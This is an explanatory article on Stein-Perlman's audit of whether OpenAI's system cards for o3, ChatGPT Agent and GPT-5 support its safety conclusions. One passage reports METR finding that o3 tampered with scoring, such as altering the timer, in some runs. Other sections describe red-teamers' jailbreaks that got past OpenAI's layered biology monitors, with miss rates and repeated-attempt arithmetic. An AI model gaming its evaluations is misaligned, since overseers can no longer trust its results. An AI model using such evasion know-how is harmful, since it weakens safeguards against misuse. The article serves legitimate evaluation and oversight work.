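# AI Safety Claims Analysis and its audit of OpenAI's system cards

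## What is AI Safety Claims Analysis, and what does it check OpenAI against?

AI Safety Claims Analysis is a website on which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman examined AI companies' claims that their models are safe. He put it online in beta in late May 2025. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests its major new models for the ability to help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar harms, publishes results, and draws a conclusion about the risk. Its competitors Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much the same. On the site (the audit, for short), Stein-Perlman assessed whether the published results support the conclusion.

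### Two websites, one author

Stein-Perlman already ran a broader site, AI Lab Watch, launched on 30 April 2024. It listed safety measures that leading AI companies could take and scored the companies on them. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated, and wrote that it "is just me". When a reader of the post remarked that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic, he agreed and said this was hard to capture in objective criteria using public information.

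Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch a year later. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (26 May 2025), he said he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the page mostly as a collection of information. He announced the audit at about the same time, in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025). As far as he knew, it was "approximately the only analysis" of the companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. He expected to add much more in June and tentatively planned to extend it from tests to safeguards.

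He gives his reasons at the end of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He wrote that such tests are a crucial part of how companies prepare for very dangerous models, but that the companies were running and interpreting them poorly and were not improving. He added that some experts knew this but nobody had written it up. He published on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people who work on AI safety talk to each other, and his posts assume readers know the jargon. A commenter had once urged him to make a simpler, more shareable version of AI Lab Watch. He answered that this would take a lot of resources and that he expected somebody else to do it.

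The audit is one person's reading of public documents. It gave Stein-Perlman no access to OpenAI's models, test logs or internal deliberations. He also picked his examples for effect, describing them in the launch post as "cherry-picked bad stuff" from each company's latest report. Examples chosen this way can show that a fault exists, but they are poor evidence of how common it is.

AI Lab Watch later carried a notice that it was unmaintained from September 2025. The newsletter directory Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page lists a post from that month as the latest on the accompanying blog, and Stein-Perlman's forum profile now describes his work as prioritization research for philanthropy, "Previously ailabwatch.org". The notice concerns AI Lab Watch, but Stein-Perlman had earlier commented on the state of the audit in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), where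 he linked to a new scorecard on the site and warned that parts of it did not yet cover GPT-5.

### What the audit reads

For OpenAI, the main documents are system cards, the reports it publishes with its models to give their safety test results and safeguards. The relevant part covers dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Some of these evaluations are sets of questions about laboratory work. Others are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and find a hidden piece of text.

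A score on such a test doesn't directly measure risk. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with that person working without it. A model that answers expert questions well might be of little use to a beginner who can't handle a pipette, or it might provide the patient tutoring that the beginner lacked. The score alone doesn't show which is true, so a company that infers safety from scores should explain the steps in its reasoning.

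The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompting and number of attempts used to bring out a model's full ability. Meta tested its models on a set of hacking tasks, got low scores and concluded that such models were unlikely to disrupt cyber offence and defence. When other researchers let the model reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test went from 5% to 100%. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but that Meta's argument for this conclusion was invalid. Google DeepMind raised its score on a test of AI research skill from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts, which is often realistic because a user can retry and keep the best output.

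### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI sets out its own rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The second version is dated 15 April 2025, about six weeks before the audit appeared. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories of capability meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A capability is High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

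| Tracked category | High threshold | What High requires | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with basic relevant technical training), so that they can create known threats; the comparison is with the tools of 2021 | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human help |
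| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the finding and exploiting of useful vulnerabilities | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finds and builds working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and runs novel attacks from only a high-level goal |
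| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Security controls | Amounts to a superhuman AI research scientist, or produces a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Misalignment here means that the model pursues harm or evades control on its own, without a malicious user directing it. In all three rows, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had specified none, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

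OpenAI decides in stages whether a model has reached its High or Critical capability level. Every covered model first goes through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", levels of performance set in advance that indicate the model may have reached High or Critical. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts, can check the automated results. OpenAI says the tests should approximate everything an adversary could extract, using the strongest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even then, it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

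The results go into a Capabilities Report, which OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report describes how harm could happen, which safeguards are in place to prevent it, how well they work and what risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, further testing or stronger safeguards.

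The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. Leadership may also decide without the group's participation, since the group has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that adjusting them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, sharing information to support this.

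The framework also says what OpenAI will publish, and much of the audit depends on that promise. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to release the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each tracked category and "our reasoning for the deployment decision", plus information on safeguards if the model is beyond High. It reserves the right to redact or summarise. The framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing the indicative thresholds.

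### Stein-Perlman's verdict on the rewrite

Stein-Perlman reviewed the new version in April 2025 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), describing it in the subtitle as "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks".

He mostly liked the new framework's structure. The old one tested safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. That proves little, because safeguards usually work against direct questions and fail against deliberate attempts to get around them. OpenAI now calls this approach flawed in its change log. He also welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the old version covered in one sentence, and the wide scope, which includes significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally. He even approved of the clause on competitors, because a public admission would be better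 than quiet backsliding, though he did not trust OpenAI to keep its promise to stay ahead of a careless rival.

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is about the High standard's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, OpenAI advertised stronger requirements for what those words mean in practice. Stein-Perlman found that the words could describe the right standard for any level of danger, so they don't set a specific one. The framework lists kinds of evidence a company might offer, such as evidence that the model resists attempts to talk it out of refusing or that monitors catch abusers in time, but it doesn't specify how strong the evidence has to be.

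The thresholds have the same problem. He could not tell whether High in biology means enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or all of them. The cybersecurity wording stresses automation, but a model might make human hackers far more capable well before it automates anything. Only the cybersecurity row clearly triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI counts good behaviour in tests, or in past models, as possible evidence for those safeguards, so a model that misbehaved catastrophically but very rarely would pass.

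He also objected to the "lower bound" sentence because the tests are meant to put an upper limit on what a model can do. A lower bound gives that limit only if a margin is added for what better elicitation might find. OpenAI says it accounts for the uncertainty in its assessments but doesn't say how. Outside checks had weakened too. The old framework promised independent audits of the results, a promise he said OpenAI ignored, while the new one offers third-party evaluation where OpenAI considers it warranted.

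In the same post, Stein-Perlman calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety" and advises treating it as a company that does whatever its leadership wants. A reader may discount these judgements of character, but anyone can check his points about wording against the framework, and they mostly hold up. He slightly overstates one when he writes that there is nothing on the details of elicitation, since the framework does name settings, refusals and supporting software. But it gives no number of attempts or amount of effort, so an outsider could not use it to tell a good test from a low-effort one.

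### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

A company can show that its model lacks a dangerous capability, or that the model is safe despite having it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* starts from this distinction, which matches the framework's two documents, the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report.

An argument from incapability needs tests that would have found the ability if it were there, so weak elicitation can undermine it. An argument from safeguards can hold even if the model has the ability, but it has to account for people who try hard to bypass the safeguards and for thieves who might copy the model and remove them. OpenAI relied on the first argument for deep research and o3, in the first half of 2025. Starting with ChatGPT Agent in July, it relied on the second for biology, which made its safeguards "load-bearing", meaning that the claim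 of safety rested on them.

### The questions

Stein-Perlman's posts keep coming back to five questions about a company's report.

1. Does it give the results? Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks and shared nothing. OpenAI normally does publish scores, so its difficulties tend to start further down the list.
2. How do the results translate into risk? If a model matches human experts on a biology test, the report should explain why it nevertheless could not lift a novice over the High threshold.
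3. What result would change the conclusion? OpenAI's framework calls for indicative thresholds set in advance, so the company ought to have an answer on file. Stein-Perlman thinks that explaining this, and how a company interprets its results, "should be easy".
4. Was the elicitation good? Here he concedes that improvement costs more, and that "systematic analysis is impossible based on public information". An outsider sees a few signs, such as whether the model had internet access or more than one try.
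5. Does the report show that the company meets its own standard? For a model below High, that means a reasoned finding that it has not crossed the line. For a model above it, the report has to show safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and with no stated level of assurance OpenAI can claim to have met that standard on almost any evidence.

A bad answer leaves a claim unsupported but does not show that it is false. Stein-Perlman says some of the companies' odd choices may be justified, or at least better than the published summaries suggest. He also doubts how much the tests matter, since he does not expect their results to change companies' safeguards or release decisions much.

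## Did OpenAI's tests show that deep research and o3 lacked dangerous capabilities?

In biology they didn't. In cybersecurity OpenAI had a better case, though it never named a score that would have counted against it.

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web over many steps and writes up what it finds. It runs on an early version of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published system cards for deep research on 25 February 2025 and for o3 on 16 April, and both concluded that the model fell below High in every category. Stein-Perlman disputed this in June, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He wrote that the biology results even "seem to suggest" that o3 had dangerous capabilities. His main, more modest point was that the scores looked strong, OpenAI hadn't explained why they nevertheless indicated safety, and poor elicitation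 had probably lowered them.

OpenAI assessed the two models under different versions of its Preparedness Framework. It assessed deep research under the older version, which also tracked persuasion, and rated it Medium in every category. o3 was the first model assessed under the April 2025 version. Under both versions, a model that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats would be rated High.

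### Biology: "on the cusp"

In OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company wrote that several biology evaluations put its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" in this way. It expected them to cross the line in the near future. OpenAI (2025) repeated the passage two months later in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. (The web copy that OpenAI now hosts carries the date 1 March 2024, which is a mistake.)

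OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. It ran some of them on a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer even unsafe requests, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do.

| Test | What it asks | How o3 did | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | Helpful-only version above 20% at every stage; launch version refused all operational planning steps | None given |
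| Virology troubleshooting | 350 unpublished multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems | Above the human average | 40% average |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short-answer questions about repairing a published procedure that contains a planted error | Below the experts' consensus; only the helpful-only version with web access was not below the median expert | 54% consensus, 42% median, from 19 PhD scientists |
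| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Unpublished multiple-choice questions that should be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience | Between the two human scores | 80% consensus, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile |

Stein-Perlman wrote that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline in the table's last three rows. This is true of the virology questions but too strong for the other two tests. On tacit knowledge, o3 beat most individual experts but not the consensus, presumably the answers the experts agreed on. On ProtocolQA, only one version of the model did as well as the median expert, and none reached the consensus.

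His conclusion still holds after the correction. A novice would benefit from a tutor as good as one ordinary expert and wouldn't need one as good as a panel. The version without refusals and with web access is also the right one for judging what the model can do, as opposed to what it will agree to do.

o3's result on an outside test was more striking. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test out of hard laboratory problems whose answers are not supposed to be on the internet. In its recommended format, test-takers must pick all the correct statements from a list and no incorrect ones. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test.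 Stein-Perlman later cited the same comparison as o3 outscoring 94% of the expert virologists on questions in their specialties. OpenAI's card includes only the easier single-answer format, which has a human average of 40%.

It is also odd that OpenAI used the same "on the cusp" wording in February and April, even though scores on open-ended ProtocolQA jumped in between. The best score in the deep research card is 28%, well below the median expert's 42%, while the best o3 version was no longer below that median. Some of the gain may come from online discussion of the questions, a risk OpenAI acknowledges. Still, OpenAI doesn't explain what would put a model past that point.

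The deep research card contains one piece of evidence about novices. Outside experts who saw OpenAI's results and used the model a little indicated that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. But the threshold is about meaningful help, and a model could help a novice a great deal without fully enabling them. The o3 card has no equivalent evidence. In its summary, OpenAI writes that o3 can help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, and that this risk is limited because experts already know a lot, but this argument does not cover novices.

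### An earlier complaint about o1-preview

Luca Righetti, a researcher who writes about AI and biological risk, had raised much the same problem in October 2024. OpenAI had just released o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, and had said that the model couldn't meaningfully help novices because it couldn't replace hands-on laboratory skill. Righetti proposed that the written tests behind this claim support it if they are clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly fails them.

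AI Safety Claims Analysis found no clear failure by o1-preview. The model scored 81% on the original multiple-choice ProtocolQA, while human experts with Google had scored about 79%, a comparison missing from OpenAI's card. A near-final version of the model scored 69% on the tacit knowledge test, but OpenAI published no human score. On a test about planning DNA cloning experiments, the model scored 39% and experts scored 60%, but only the experts had specialist software.

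OpenAI's 2025 cards are better on several of these points. The company made ProtocolQA harder by removing the multiple-choice options, recruited 19 scientists to set a baseline, and published expert scores for the tacit knowledge test. But the results still don't satisfy Righetti's rule, because a score between the typical expert and the expert consensus isn't a clear failure.

### Hacking: scores without a pass mark

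OpenAI gave two reasons for ruling out High capability in cybersecurity for o3. The model did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, and it could not complete simulated attacks on realistic networks unless OpenAI gave it part of the solution.

OpenAI tested the model on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, which its in-house expert sorted by the skill they require. The model worked on a Linux machine with standard hacking tools and got credit for a challenge if it found the hidden text, or flag, at least once in 12 attempts.

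| Model | High-school level | College level | Professional level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, without web access | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| Deep research, with web access | 92% | 91% | 70% |
| o3, without web access | 89% | 68% | 59% |

Stein-Perlman objected that deep research gets 70% on the professional challenges "without being allowed to use the internet", and that OpenAI doesn't state what score would indicate danger. In the text of the card, 70% is the launched model's score *with* the internet. He may have meant a pre-launch version that OpenAI specially tuned for tests without web access, but its score isn't in the text.

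Web access inflated the results. OpenAI found many runs in which the model had looked up a published solution. Excluding those runs cut the success rate for single attempts at the professional challenges from 29.6% to 17.7%, about the same as without browsing. So 70% overstates what the launched version could do against a system with no published solution.

Stein-Perlman is right that the pass mark is missing. OpenAI wrote that the 70% met its Medium indicator and fell short of its High one, so it had a High indicator to compare with, but it published no number. If the indicator was a simple percentage on these challenges, it was above 70, but a reader can't tell whether it was 75 or 100. Two months later, when o3 scored 59%, OpenAI explained only that the model hadn't sufficiently succeeded. Ho and Berg found the same gap in biology, where none of OpenAI's evaluations had a clear risk threshold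 of its own. They accept that companies sometimes withhold details to avoid spreading dangerous information, but it is hard to see how that would apply to a pass mark for public hacking puzzles.

OpenAI gives a good reason not to read too much into these puzzles. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player knows that a weakness exists, gets a hint about how to start, and faces no defenders. A real intruder has to find weaknesses, chain several together, and avoid detection. A model could therefore do very well on the puzzles and still be a poor hacker. But this also makes a middling score weak evidence about real hacking ability, so OpenAI needed the second reason.

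The second reason is stronger because it at least rests on a clear failure at something close to the real task. OpenAI built two simulated networks. One imitated a small online retailer, where the model started on one machine and had to work its way to sensitive data in cloud storage. The other, which OpenAI deliberately made easier, had just two machines and a short route between them. No model completed either scenario unaided or when given a rough plan, even with 12 attempts. Once OpenAI supplied part of the attack code, o3 completed both fairly reliably.

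Pattern Labs, an outside security company, got results that support the same conclusion. OpenAI reports that o3 solved 16 of Pattern Labs' 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. Stein-Perlman's post leaves out these findings, which favor OpenAI.

There is still a gap in the evidence, because the simulated networks mostly test whole operations, and a model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The evidence on that ability comes from the puzzles and from Pattern Labs' challenges, where o3's average success rate on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 29%. That is probably below any reasonable threshold for High, but OpenAI didn't set one.

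### How many attempts should count?

The elicitation objection is that OpenAI's scores understate what its models can do. Stein-Perlman's reasons include missing tools, models that give up too early and answers in the wrong format, all of which a real user could fix. OpenAI describes an example of the format problem in the o3 card, where it suspected that o3-mini, an earlier small model, had done badly on one coding test partly because it had trouble specifying its tools correctly.

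His specific complaint about OpenAI concerns AI research tasks, on which it gave models a single attempt. The arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of attempts. It fails in 80%, so the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

So the same model scores 20% under one rule and 89% under the other. A similar change caused Google DeepMind's jump from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

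The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but in real tests the chance varies by challenge. Allowing 12 attempts instead of one more than doubled the share of professional hacking challenges that deep research with web access solved, from 29.6% to 70%. If each challenge had offered the same 29.6% chance every time, 12 attempts would have given more than 98%. The actual score was lower because the model can solve some challenges nearly every time and others almost never, and retrying doesn't help much with the harder ones.

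Whether several attempts should count depends on whether the user can recognise a successful one. In hacking challenges, finding the flag confirms success, which is a reason for OpenAI's 12 attempts there. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, OpenAI defends single attempts because a working engineer has to write a fix without seeing the tests used to check it. That is reasonable, although engineers can often write tests themselves. Anthropic once counted a task as passed after one success in ten tries for a different reason, which Stein-Perlman quotes in a footnote to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Anthropic reasoned that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved to succeed much more often without great effort. On this view, the extra attempts are an easy way to estimate what better elicitation would find, and it matters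 less whether the user can recognise the successful one.

Automatic checking can also go wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, asked o3 to make a piece of code run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, the model tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer. A company that kept the highest-scoring of ten runs would sometimes keep one in which the model had cheated, so allowing more attempts makes a test fair only if someone checks the winning answers.

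One result in the o3 card looks like a sign of weak elicitation. On PaperBench, where a model has to reproduce published AI research from scratch, o3 scored 18%, the older o1 scored 23%, and the smaller o4-mini scored 24%. The set-up may have suited o3 badly, since o3 did better than any earlier OpenAI model on SWE-bench Verified and had the highest score on a test that uses OpenAI's own code changes. It is also possible that o3 really was worse than o1 at reproducing research. OpenAI used PaperBench and similar open-ended tests to argue that its models lacked High capability in AI self-improvement.

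OpenAI acknowledges throughout both cards that its tests give only a lower bound on the models' capabilities. It adds that better elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance", but it doesn't estimate by how much.

### Would good answers help anyone in a laboratory?

The best defence of OpenAI's conclusion is that even high scores on written tests may be weak evidence of practical danger. One commenter on the June post thought companies were right to set high bars, because current tests don't require a model to hold a long project in memory or learn as it goes, and those abilities account for much of the difference between test scores and real usefulness. If so, weak elicitation would also matter less. Another commenter took the opposite view of hacking tests and said that Anthropic's Sonnet 4 could already find unknown vulnerabilities if the user was skilled enough, but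 neither commenter offered data.

Ho and Berg examined the biology tests and found that a model that does badly on them probably adds little risk, but that the meaning of a good result is "highly ambiguous". ProtocolQA, for instance, asks a model to find a planted error, when a real attacker could often look up the correct procedure. Written questions also don't measure hands-on skill or the difficulty of getting a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg thought that sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of manual skill, and that high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test deserved special weight. They concluded that existing tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but couldn't rule it out.

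This is close to Stein-Perlman's position. It also undermines OpenAI's use of the tests, because if only low scores are informative, o3's fairly high scores can't support a finding that the model was below the threshold.

Righetti was a senior author of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a laboratory trial run in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were randomly assigned to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

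Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of significance) and had a higher completion rate at nearly every intermediate step. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

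These results make it more plausible that OpenAI was right about o3, but the trial had only nine completions in total and could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. An effect near the top of that range might well count as meaningful help, but OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how much help is meaningful.

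AI models helped novices much more on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on written and coding tasks in biology from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them near or above expert level. The advantage disappeared on one virology test where everybody received the key scientific paper, perhaps because the models had been helping novices find the right paper. Together with the laboratory trial, this suggests that written tests do exaggerate how much models help in practice, at least for models from mid-2025.

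OpenAI could not have relied on either study in April 2025, since both came out in February 2026. It released o3 based on written tests that didn't settle the question, and reported no laboratory trial of its own in the system card. Its conclusion may have been true, but the card doesn't give enough grounds for it.

OpenAI does not appear to have responded directly to the audit, and nobody replying under the June post identifies as an OpenAI employee. The company's public statements did become more cautious that summer. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in June that the company expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High in biology, according to Fortune (2025). In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

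## Did OpenAI show that its safeguards made ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 safe?

With ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI stopped arguing that its newest model was too weak in biology to be dangerous and began arguing that its safeguards would work. It published decent evidence that the safeguards made misuse harder, but almost nothing on whether somebody could steal the model. For ChatGPT Agent, it didn't address misalignment.

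On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which combined deep research with Operator, an earlier tool that controls a web browser, and could also run code. OpenAI reasoned in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that each recent gain in biology might look minor, but that several together could carry a model over the High threshold. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and, again as a precaution, treated its reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology, but for a different reason. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the aim was mainly to prepare the organisation for later updates, and the model "remains on the cusp".

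### Similar scores, different status

Stein-Perlman added a page on ChatGPT Agent to the audit and summarised it in a post, *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* (2025). He observed that the model performed much like o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. If ChatGPT Agent's scores in July justified caution, o3's scores in April arguably did too.

The ChatGPT Agent card mostly supports him. The new model did no better than earlier ones on virology troubleshooting, and on tacit knowledge it again scored between the strong individual expert and the consensus. It had the highest score on ProtocolQA, but only after OpenAI removed more runs in which a model might have found the answers online, which lowered o3's best result from 43%. After that correction, no model reached the median expert's 42%, which slightly weakens the case against o3.

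SecureBio did find that ChatGPT Agent outperformed o3 on tasks that involve combining many sources. On ten questions that required searching the literature, ChatGPT Agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biases the comparison against o3, but its testers thought the new research ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

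GPT-5 scored 41.4% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, against 42.0% for o3 and 22.6% for human experts. This time OpenAI did publish an indicative threshold for a new test on troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures. It set the threshold at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. In its comments on the result, OpenAI notes that GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point but doesn't discuss the threshold.

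The biosecurity discussion in NTI's *Risky Business* calls the High classification of ChatGPT Agent a "significant step". It was a sensible precaution.

### Misuse: how well do the safeguards hold?

OpenAI worries most about a person who keeps probing the model for weeks or months. It trains the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to keep its answers general on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. An automated monitor then checks user messages, tool calls and final answers. A fast classifier flags anything about biology and passes it to a second model, which assesses whether the content is dangerous and can block it. OpenAI also bans offending users and fixes weaknesses as it learns of them, partly through a bounty programme for outside researchers.

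Stein-Perlman reported test results for ChatGPT Agent of 88% and 97% for the training and 84% for the monitor, each from different material.

| Safeguard | Test material | ChatGPT Agent | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Prompts from experienced testers with relevant PhDs who were trying to extract forbidden information | 87.9% safe answers | 92.1% |
| Safety training | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe answers | 95.7% |
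| Second stage of the monitor | Hard examples, including some that an earlier version had missed | 83.8% of dangerous examples caught | Same monitor, not retested |

OpenAI deliberately made the monitor's test hard, so the monitor probably does better on ordinary traffic. But the 84% figure covers only the second stage. In a separate test, the fast classifier missed 4% of biology content, and content it misses never reaches the second stage. About a third of the monitor's alarms on the hard examples were false, which OpenAI accepted to catch more harmful content.

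Even high rates can fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose that the training misses 12% of attempts, the monitor misses 16%, and the two fail independently. The share of attempts that pass both is

0.12 × 0.16 = 0.0192,

or about 2%. The chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts gets through is then

1 − (1 − 0.0192)^50 ≈ 0.62.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of the real risk. The two rates come from different test sets, both harder than typical use. A request that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past the monitor, which would raise the 2%. On the other hand, OpenAI intends its bans and fixes to stop a person long before the fiftieth attempt. Making a weapon would also take help with many steps, so one dangerous answer would not be enough.

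For this reason OpenAI concentrated on universal jailbreaks, techniques that repeatedly defeat the safeguards. Someone who has one no longer depends on luck, so the important question is how hard they are to find. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven that worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched them all. The institute had information that an ordinary attacker would lack, including the monitor's reasoning. The safety organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the product and found three partial weaknesses, none of which defeated every layer of the safeguards. It judged ChatGPT Agent more resistant than comparable models.

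Stein-Perlman objected that although OpenAI had fixed the holes testers found in its safeguards, it was unclear how hard the next one would be to find. In its own framework, OpenAI suggests measurements that would help, such as testers' success with a given amount of resources and how long it takes to patch a new jailbreak. The ChatGPT Agent card gives no patching times and little information about testers' effort.

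The GPT-5 card gives a better account of testing effort. Nineteen testers with PhDs in biological fields spent about 380 hours attacking the model through the API, the interface that lets developers build it into their own software. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks, about one for every eight hours of work. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information of practical use for weapons, and that the monitor would have blocked all three. On a platform run by the company Gray Swan, testers made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 successful ones, just under 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

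The UK institute again got further, finding one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the card. It argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account. The GPT-5 results suggest that an expert could get past the model's training in about a day, and that getting past the whole system was much harder but possible.

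OpenAI therefore relies heavily on bans. Stein-Perlman doubted that they would work because he expected offenders to use several accounts. OpenAI says it has measures against returning users but reports no test of them. In its one enforcement exercise, two days of testers' traffic went through the normal review process, and staff banned the accounts. This shows that OpenAI can catch a first account, but it doesn't show whether the banned person could return with another. Keeping people out became harder with GPT-5, the first High model that OpenAI offered through the API, because the person typing may be a customer of another company. OpenAI introduced an optional field that developers can use to tell their users apart, and said it might revoke access for developers who refused to use it after repeated dangerous requests.

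OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT Agent, with its safeguards in place, helped novices much. Contractors with scientific backgrounds outside biology took hour-long quizzes about two known biological agents, one quiz with ordinary web resources and the other with ChatGPT Agent available. For one biological agent, the average score was 45% without the model and 51% with it. For the other, it was 38% without the model and 37% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so the result does not rule out a moderate one. The quizzes also lasted only an hour, while OpenAI's account of the threat involves weeks or months. Yet OpenAI cites this result as its reason for thinking users are unlikely to assemble dangerous information piece by piece over many sessions.

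### Security: who could steal the model?

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, can run it without OpenAI's monitor or bans and can easily disable its refusals.

The usual scale for protection against such theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* by the research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which is the protection a company needs against the matching class of attacker. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes SL1 as enough to stop amateurs and SL3 as the level for cybercrime syndicates or insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) defines SL5 as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most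 capable state hackers.

OpenAI doesn't use this scale. Its High standard for security lists practices such as layered defences, strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits, but doesn't specify how capable an attacker they should stop. OpenAI had to meet this standard under the framework once it treated ChatGPT Agent as High.

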